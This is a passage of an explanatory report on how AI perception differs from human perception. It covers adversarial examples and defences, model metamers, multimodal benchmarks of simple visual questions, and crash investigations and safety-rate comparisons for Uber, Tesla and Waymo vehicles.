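A third explanation, from Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), concerns how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has numbers, as long as few features occur at once. Each feature then overlaps slightly with others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many features a little, so that their overlaps add up in the same direction, as in the pixel sum. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective. Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real image classifier, and they say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

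These explanations are compatible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects overlap to the account by Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained to resist attacks drop their non-robust features, so the remaining features overlap less. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the features people cannot see are small patterns linked to the larger ones they recognise.

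### Do the alterations affect people?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob it had labelled a bagel. Participants guessed AlexNet's label for each pattern. They were right 74% of the time when choosing between two labels, and about nine in ten participants did better than chance when choosing among all 48.

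That last figure can include people who rarely agreed with the machine, because anyone who matched it on two of 48 images counted as better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that people had matched the machine on about 10% of images, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants had matched it on half of the images. Some of the matches came from images that looked like their labels, such as a chain-link fence.

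Dujmović and colleagues then changed the incorrect labels offered alongside the machine's answer. For an image of a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were things that might also contain such a curve, such as a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Over ten images, people agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were similar in this way, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. People could see roughly what had prompted the machine's answer, but the image gave them little reason to prefer that answer to similar ones. The network had chosen from 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence.

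*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slight alterations to real photographs influence people at all. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks more likely to classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other as a truck. They then asked which copy looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy altered towards the named class in 52% of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations did so in 85.3%.

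With nearly 400 participants, the 2-point difference from chance was statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. But when people had to name what was in a single picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps. Human vision is evidently sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but they affect it so weakly that they rarely change what a person sees. This influence would make no practical difference to a driver facing an altered stop sign.

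### Inputs that only a model recognises

Besides adversarial examples, in which a small change to an input greatly changes a model's response, researchers can look for large changes that leave the response almost the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with random noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural picture. Later layers then respond similarly, so the network gives both inputs the same label. The adjusted noise is called a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that look the same to people.

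If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object. Participants sorted the images from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They recognised many of the images made from early layers but did little better than guessing on those made from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Feather and colleagues found a similar decline with two speech networks when listeners tried to identify a word from a list of 793.

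Changes in training made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not close the gap between people and networks. Training on adversarial examples helped most, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Metamers that people could not recognise were usually also hard for other networks to recognise, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the quirks of individual models.

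In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed this up by making images that matched the responses of several networks at once. The images became recognisable for groups of convolutional networks, even when they matched responses in late layers, but not for standard vision transformers. The quirks of individual models may therefore not fully explain why such images are unrecognisable. However, they measured recognisability with other networks and did not test people.

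Metamers show that a network can label ordinary pictures as people do and still classify inputs as "bus" that contain nothing a person would call a bus. Making a metamer from random noise takes thousands of calculated adjustments, so metamers do not show that a camera will often mistake random noise for a bus.

### Signs, light, lasers and sound

Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually cannot edit a camera's output, so they have to change the scene in a way that works from different distances and angles and in different lighting. Changes of one brightness step would be lost, so physical attacks generally use visible patterns on stickers or posters, which cover only part of the picture but can alter it strongly. In the linear example, a patch that covers 5% of the values and changes each by half the brightness range could move the score by up to 7,526 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 38. People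 can see such a sticker but still recognise the sign.

Attackers can also use light. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used cheap equipment to project a pattern onto a stop sign, and an AI system classified it as a 30 mph speed limit sign. People could hardly see the change.

Lidar has a different weakness. It measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse, so a pulse from another source can register as a surface that is not there, and strong interference can hide real surfaces. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have studied such attacks on cameras, lidar and radar. These attacks falsify the sensor data before recognition begins. A person looking at the same point cloud might also be misled, so a successful attack of this type does not show that machines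 and people recognise things differently.

Small changes can also add up in sound, since one second of speech at the usual sampling rate contains 16,000 values. A loudspeaker, the echoes in a room and a microphone all alter those values, so a change that works in a sound file may fail when played aloud. The speech metamers suggest that a voice-controlled vehicle could in principle respond to a command that its passengers hear as meaningless noise. But Feather and colleagues gave their sounds directly to the networks and did not play them to a device across a room.

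### Tests on production cars

Most experiments with stickers have used research models. In a paper from a February 2025 security conference, Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They reproduced the three published methods of hiding signs that had already worked on models they were not designed for. They had no access to the cars' software, so they calculated the patterns using two publicly available detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

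Two of the cars could recognise stop signs, and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs. With three methods and two detectors, this gave 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one in three drives. They drove on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

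Without stickers, every car recognised every sign. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models.

Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The results also come from a single speed in good light. The researchers recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car ran a stop sign, and an attentive driver would still see the sign.

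One reason for the failures may be that three of the cars kept signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on this basis, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

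Memory has the opposite effect with fake signs, because a single detection is enough. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected at each of ten moments would register in 65% of approaches. Memory cannot explain all the results, because the only car without it resisted every attack, while the car on which two attacks succeeded did remember signs.

The study shows that published attacks can work reliably on a car people can buy, but that success on a research model poorly predicts success on the road. It does not cover driverless taxis, which have more sensors, or attackers who can study the target car's software.

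### How strong are the defences?

The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, a program searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the network's loss, and the network then learns from the altered picture with its correct label. Crawford and colleagues tested a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 against an attack that took 100 steps to find each alteration. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network still classified correctly.

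| Largest change to any value | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 87.8 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 83.2 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 61.6 |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training greatly reduces the errors caused by altered pictures, but at 8/255 the attack still succeeds on more than a quarter of the pictures that the network would otherwise get right. The training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 6 percentage points and gives little protection against changes of 16/255. People make few errors with changes of that size, although Veerabadran and colleagues tested them on different and larger pictures.

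A certified bound is a proof that no change up to a given size will alter the answer. It covers every attack within that size, whereas testing against one attack cannot show that a better attack would fail. In the linear example, changes of 1/255 can move the score by at most 5.9, so they cannot reverse a gap of 7 between "school bus" and "lorry". The bound gives no guarantee if the gap is 3.

For deep networks this calculation is much harder. Sotoudeh and Thakur explain that exact methods covering all inputs can take exponentially longer as networks grow, while faster methods are less precise. Their method is fast and exact, but only for inputs along a single line. They applied it to a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. They found a region where the network advised a strong left turn within a stretch where it otherwise advised a weak one. A check at separate points had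 missed this region.

A certificate also applies only to the type of change it specifies. A proof for changes of 1/255 to every pixel does not cover a sticker that changes 5% of the picture by half the brightness range. Nobody can list everything that might happen to a road sign, so these proofs are more useful for ruling out particular weaknesses than for guaranteeing that a car will read signs correctly.

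### Camouflage and the crash record

Camouflage also exploits weaknesses in human recognition. A net that matches the surrounding leaves removes the outline and contrast that both a person and a camera would use to find a vehicle. An adversarial pattern leaves most of the outline and contrast in place and adds something that mainly affects the machine's recognition.

The difference affects which precautions work. Amoroso and colleagues argue that human control can prevent disasters because a human operator would never mistake a bus for an ostrich after such small changes. This is a good argument if the operator sees the picture and has time to look at it, but a much weaker one if the operator sees only the label "ostrich". A human check also adds little against good camouflage. The two kinds of alteration can overlap, since the small patches in one set of images that Zhou and Firestone used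 sometimes looked like miniature versions of the object the machine reported.

No investigator appears to have publicly traced a real road crash to an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues describe missed signs and sudden braking as potential hazards, and Amoroso and colleagues treat attacks on weapons as a future possibility. Removing a stop sign would be an easier way to cause a crash, because it would also work on human drivers and require no knowledge of the car's software. An adversarial attack might also go unnoticed. To identify one, investigators would need the original camera frames and the version of the software that processed them, and the sticker or projector might be gone by the time they arrived.

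## Visual tasks that are easy for people

Models also make mistakes on unaltered pictures that people find easy. Error consistency, the main measure in the laboratory comparisons, does not count these mistakes separately. Several benchmarks from 2026 do, by testing multimodal models on questions that people can easily answer.

These models matter for navigation because robotics researchers have begun using them to control machines. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2026. Nine general-purpose models wrote and ran the code that directed a simulated humanoid robot with a camera on its head, while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for finding a way around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. Such failures can result from poor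 control as well as from poor vision. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts, and in all 10 after a change to the control software.

### Questions that three people answered correctly

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight multimodal models on 2,876 short questions about pictures. Three adults had independently answered each question, with 60 seconds to do so and the option to zoom in. The researchers normally kept a question only if all three answered correctly and none found it ambiguous, but they could keep it despite one person's mistake if a further review found it clear. They also removed questions that could be answered without the picture.

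Each model had three tries at every question, and a question counted as solved if any try was correct. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% of the questions, and the weakest model solved 24.0%. GPT-6 Astra solved 90% of the questions about shapes and 84% of those about following a line, but only 27.5% of the 131 counting questions, and no other model did better at counting.

Some wrong answers show what the models relied on. One picture shows a comic-book speech bubble with the letters "cirto". Four of the strongest models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. Whisper makes a similar mistake when it replaces a slip of the tongue with the word the speaker intended. The same four models also said in every try that a fox glancing to the left was looking at the viewer. Their answers to other questions varied widely. When asked how many rings matched the colour of a marked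 one, they gave totals from 16 to 171, where the correct answer was 106. GPT-6 Astra alone answered 56, 78 and 121.

A person would need to count almost two rings per second to count 106 in 60 seconds, so that question hardly seems easy. Agreement among three people is also fairly weak evidence that a question is easy. If 80% of people can answer a question, three people chosen at random will all get it right 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so the benchmark may include questions that a fifth of people would miss. Su and colleagues did not estimate how well a wider group would do, so the models' scores should not be compared with a human score of 100%.

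*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports human and model scores on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. The gap is far too large to come from a few ambiguous questions, though all six models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

### Familiar objects with the wrong number of parts

A model may miscount for at least two reasons. It may be bad at counting, or it may give the usual number for that kind of object. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using 554 pairs of computer-generated pictures. One picture in each pair shows a familiar object as it normally is, and the other changes the number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Most of the numbers are small, so counting should be easy.

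Sixteen models chose the right number for 91.6% of the normal pictures but only 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' wrong answers on altered pictures, 77% were the usual number. Models made this error especially often when parts were missing, in about two thirds of those cases. A model can therefore score well on normal pictures without counting, by giving the usual number, such as four wheels for a car.

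The human scores somewhat overstate how accurate one person would be, because each answer is the majority choice of 25 people who saw the picture for a few seconds. If each person were right only 80% of the time, the majority would still be right more than 99.9% of the time. The main test also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for four models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points on average. Warning models that the counts might be unrealistic raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

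Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to understand how expectation can outweigh a picture. They gave four small models a question with a passage and a picture that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the picture showed a blue one. They then blurred the picture or replaced words in the passage at random. The models' preferences shifted gradually towards the more reliable source, roughly according to this rule:

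ln(P(text's answer) / P(picture's answer)) = w_T × e_T + w_V × e_V + prior

Here e_T and e_V measure how strongly the text and the picture favour the text's answer, w_T and w_V are the weights the model gives to each source, and the prior is the model's bias towards or against that answer when it has neither source. Suppose both weights are 1, the passage contributes +2, the picture −3 and the prior +0.5. The sum is −0.5, which gives "grey" a probability of 38%. If blur weakens the picture's contribution to −1.5, the sum becomes +1 and the probability rises to 73%.

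The rule accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth, including for combinations of damage not used to fit the weights. People combine conflicting senses in a similar way. Barua and colleagues did not test counting, but under the same rule, a model would report four legs on a five-legged dog whenever its expectation was stronger than the evidence it took from the picture.

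### Judging the slant of a surface

The dots on a polka-dot cloth look smaller and flatter where the cloth slopes away from the viewer. People can judge the slope from these changes alone, though not accurately. In earlier experiments with regular dots, they judged the slope to be only about 56% of its true value, and they judged ridges to be steeper than equally steep valleys. They could tell a ridge from a valley about 86% of the time.

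Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, showed models 400 pictures of a dotted surface with a fold in it and asked for the angle. The answers clustered on a few round numbers instead of rising and falling with the true slant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered exactly −45° for 301 of the pictures, and Qwen3.6 answered 0° for 274. Twelve recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, all showed some clustering. The true slant accounted for no more than 16% of the variation in any model's answers, and all twelve performed close to chance at telling ridges from valleys.

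The machine's error here clearly differs in kind from the human one. People report 56% of the true slant, so someone who knows this can correct a judgment of 28° to 50°. The machine gives the same answer for three quarters of the pictures, so no correction can recover the slant from that answer.

These errors may arise after the image has been processed. A multimodal model usually has one network that processes the image and passes lists of numbers to a language model, which writes the answer. In three openly available models, Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to the numbers that reached the language model, and the formula predicted the slant of new pictures with an average error of 10° to 15°. The language model therefore received information about the slant that it did not express. CounterCount points to a similar problem, since models that answered with the usual number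 gave less attention to the parts they were supposed to count, and strengthening that attention reduced the error.

A robotics developer might therefore get better results by reading a slope directly from the vision network than by asking the model to state it. Training on the task also reduced one small model's average error from 48° to 5° after 2,000 labelled pictures, and the model then told ridges from valleys correctly 97% of the time, more often than people did. Its answers still clustered, but around many more values. Developers can fix a weakness like this once they know about it, but object-recognition tests would not have revealed it.

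### Right once and right every time

A robot that uses a model to check whether the path is clear usually acts on the first answer. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% on HumanSightBench is how often it was right at least once in three tries. Su and colleagues do not report how often it was right all three times, which could be nearly as high or much lower.

Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, and that its tries are independent. It gets a question wrong three times with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so it is right at least once 65.7% of the time. It is right three times in three only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. A second model that always answers 65.6% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest would have almost the same benchmark score:

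| | One try | At least once in three | Three times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every question | 30% | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| Always right on some questions, always wrong on others | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.6% |

Asking the first model three times and taking the majority answer would be less accurate than asking once, because at least two of the three answers would be right only 21.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is probably between these extremes, since it repeated its error about the fox but gave three different counts of the rings.

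*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that Google DeepMind designed to measure this difference. It has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers tested 18 models on each question repeatedly.

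The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Under a strict rule that required correct answers across both the variants and the repeated tries, they averaged 86%. Occasional independent errors could produce a drop of this size, because even four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Weaker models dropped much further. One solved at least 98.5% of the families under a lenient rule that allows several tries, but only 18.6% under the strict rule.

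Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that only 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture, so pictures caused a disproportionate share of the errors. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols.

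### How the choice of questions affects the score

The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results about how well the best models see. If a model needs to be right only once in several tries, the top five models on the First Exam score 100%, while the best model on HumanSightBench scores 65.6%. The scoring rules favour HumanSightBench, so they cannot explain the difference.

Much of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Even if each model answers a question correctly 97% of the time, there is a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) that at least one of the 20 answers will be wrong. The First Exam can therefore contain many questions that models nearly always answer correctly. Su and colleagues instead removed questions that models already answered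 too well, but they do not disclose which models they used or where they set the limit. A strict limit would leave mostly questions that models repeatedly get wrong.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a delivery robot's camera provides pictures for 10,000 questions. Models answer 9,800 of them correctly 97% of the time and the other 200 correctly 10% of the time, and every answer is independent. The same model then gets very different scores:

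| Questions kept | Number kept | Correct on one try |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10,000 | 95% |
| Those with at least one error in 20 answers | about 4,670 | 93% |
| Those with four errors in four answers | about 130 | 10% |

The benchmarks differ in other ways too. Every question in HumanSightBench needs a picture, and many depend on small details such as single letters. Its evaluation also included no models from Google or Anthropic. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the selection alone.

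Both benchmarks show that current models fail on some pictures that people read easily, which supports a limited version of the ICRC's claim about mistakes "that a human never would" make. Neither gives an error rate for ordinary scenes. They cannot show whether people or models make more errors overall, because they leave out questions that are hard for people and easy for models, such as those about the sticker-covered photographs on which the best models far outperformed people. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to draw frames at random from the cameras of working vehicles, without discarding the easy ones, and put the same questions to people and models.

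## Navigation: crash investigations, recalls and safety rates

Benchmarks test only recognition, but a driverless car can detect an object correctly and still hit it. After detecting an object, the software must track it, predict where it will go and choose a path around it, and an error at any step can cause a crash.

### From detection to steering

A detector reports the objects in one frame at a time, and a single frame does not show whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still. A tracker matches the detections from successive frames and calculates how each object is moving. If a pedestrian is 6.0 metres to the left of a car's path and, half a second later, 5.3 metres, she is approaching the path at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in another 3.8 seconds.

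The next step predicts how this movement will continue, usually using assumptions about the type of object. A vehicle in a lane will probably follow the lane, whereas a pedestrian may cross it. A planner then compares the predicted paths with the car's own, chooses a speed and direction, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

Tracking can make up for some recognition errors. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the tracker can estimate the pedestrian's position from earlier frames. But each step after detection can also add errors, as when Waymo's cars stopped correctly for school buses and then moved off because of a wrong prediction.

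### Finding a position on a map

The car also has to determine its position, often more precisely than satellite navigation can. Uber's test cars in Arizona in 2018 could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped. According to the NTSB's report on a fatal crash that year, people first drove each route manually while the sensors recorded kerbs, lane markings, signs, slopes and buildings. When an operator switched on the self-driving system, GPS located the car. The software then kept checking the car's position by matching sensor data, mainly from lidar, to the features on the map. A drone can find its position in a similar way by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored aerial pictures.

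Matching becomes unreliable where two places look alike. Suppose that a drone is over crossroads A on a housing estate, and crossroads B, 200 metres away, looks much the same. The software can combine how well the view fits each place with how plausible each place was beforehand, given the drone's last known position and its movement since:

P(A) = fit_A × prior_A / (fit_A × prior_A + fit_B × prior_B)

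If the view's fit is 0.8 for crossroads A and 0.7 for crossroads B, and the drone's recent movement makes A 95% likely, the probability of A is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.035), or 96%. After a long flight in wind without a satellite signal, A and B may be equally likely before the view is considered, and the probability of A falls to 53%. If somebody has also felled the trees at A since the map was made, the fit there might drop to 0.1, and the software would then assign 88% to B, the wrong crossroads.

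A person with the same view and no street sign could make the same mistake, because the place itself is ambiguous. But the mistake can be serious for a vehicle, because if its position is wrong, the software also misplaces every stop line and traffic light it takes from the map.

### A changing label in Tempe

The crash that the NTSB investigated happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Cars no longer run that software, but the report is unusually informative because it gives the labels and predictions moment by moment:

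| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
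| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the software tracked her until impact. But each time her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. In the example of the approaching pedestrian, this would leave it with only the 5.3-metre measurement, not the 6.0-metre one, so it could not calculate a speed. Instead, it based its prediction on how objects with the new label usually move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and treated unknown objects as stationary.

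The software never classified her as a pedestrian. That label alone would not have ensured the right prediction, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. But if it had kept the label long enough, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

The car was 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. Even within those limits, the car needed only about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left plenty of room.

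By 1.2 seconds before impact, gentle measures could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over. The software was also designed not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until 1 second before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

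An attentive driver would be unlikely to make the software's error. A person who can't tell whether a dark shape is a cyclist or a pedestrian still remembers that it has been moving across the road. The software discarded an object's history when its label changed, because of a rule that engineers had written for combining labels with movement. The learned classifier's uncertainty became so dangerous only because of that rule, and Uber later changed the software to keep the history. The operator's failure to watch the road was a familiar human error, and the design had left her as the main safeguard.

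### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

In Tempe the sensors had detected the woman in good time. NHTSA is now investigating Tesla over cameras that may not capture the scene well enough. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person in the car must supervise. It has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021. A separate part of the software is meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

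NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026).

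In these crashes, the software detected neither the vehicle ahead nor the poor visibility. People crash in glare too, but a dazzled driver usually knows it and can slow down. If software does not detect the problem, nothing prompts it to slow down or hand over control.

The investigation summary's phrase "lost track of or never detected" does not separate tracking failures from detection failures. The summary also does not describe what the supervising drivers could see, so it cannot show whether an unaided person would have avoided these crashes. Dividing the nine crashes by the 3.2 million cars would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of the cars' miles are not driven in glare with FSD on, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

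Tesla began work on an improved visibility check in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, the agency still did not know which cars had the update.

According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, NHTSA is also examining more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes involving FSD. As with the school buses, the violations alone do not show whether recognition failed. A car that runs a red light may have misread the light, matched it to the wrong lane or calculated that it was too late to stop.

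### Floodwater, road works and school buses

One of Waymo's 2026 recalls followed a clear case of a car detecting a hazard but responding wrongly. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected system.

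People also drive into floodwater, sometimes after slowing down to look at it, so this mistake isn't obviously unique to machines. A driver may underestimate the depth or take a deliberate risk. The recall report does not give the car's estimate of the depth, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank. The software may have underestimated the danger, or estimated it correctly but had no rule requiring it to stop.

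Waymo's first remedy used weather-based restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from high-speed roads that were likely to flood. Such measures can prevent crashes immediately, but they do not make the cars any better at handling a flood that the forecast missed. In May, the company was still developing the final repair.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes failures at freeway construction zones. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned road works on six occasions. The report says the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. The report attributes this to the software wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which leaves unclear whether any of the seven cars had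 recognised the zone before entering it.

Waymo's repair addressed both possible faults. It improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Addressing both is sensible when the cause is uncertain, but a successful repair won't show which fault mattered more.

The cause is even less clear in the continuing school-bus case. Waymo's first repair, installed between 5 and 17 November 2025, made the cars stay where they were for a school bus even if they calculated that they were in its way. The violation in Austin the following January had a different immediate cause, the remote assistant's wrong answer. The software had evidently not determined whether the bus's signals were on, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not include recognition scores that would show how uncertain it was.

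That one incident cannot explain every incident after the repair. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Until NHTSA does so, nobody outside Waymo can say whether the later cars failed to detect the signals, made wrong predictions or acted on bad advice.

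Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues one. The figure would be much more informative with a count of the stopped school buses the cars met.

### Comparing crash rates

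Investigations begin with failures, so they cannot show how often a system drives safely. Researchers measure that by dividing crashes by miles driven and comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest independent comparison. It covers Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. The main difficulty was that people leave many small crashes unreported, while companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact. The researchers therefore read written accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

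They then compared Waymo's share of these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways on both sides. Waymo's own comparison is newer and covers more than five times as many miles, but the company ran it and chose a different outcome:

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes counted | Those likely to be reported to police | Those with any reported injury |
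| Waymo, per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The IIHS result rests on 64 Waymo crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% below the human rate, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. The choice of human benchmark matters more. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. IIHS used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes, and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city is still about 76% below the human rate by the IIHS method and 90% below it by Waymo's own.

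Neither comparison matches the two groups perfectly. The IIHS researchers had no human mileage by time of day or speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, so Waymo's cars may have done more of their driving on slow streets. Waymo's mileage figures come from the company itself, and other operators do not publish enough data for the same calculation.

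Another complication is that in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates per crash between driverless and human-driven vehicles. They do not explain why driverless vehicles crash less often. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less frequent. This is a good reply to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

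The comparisons are with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not make a system "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers drive.

### Different crashes

Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes from human-driven cars. Jang compared crashes of driverless vehicles from all operators with a national sample of police-reported crashes, using an AI model to sort the operators' written accounts by crash type. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also less common, but that result depends more on how well the AI model sorted the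 accounts.

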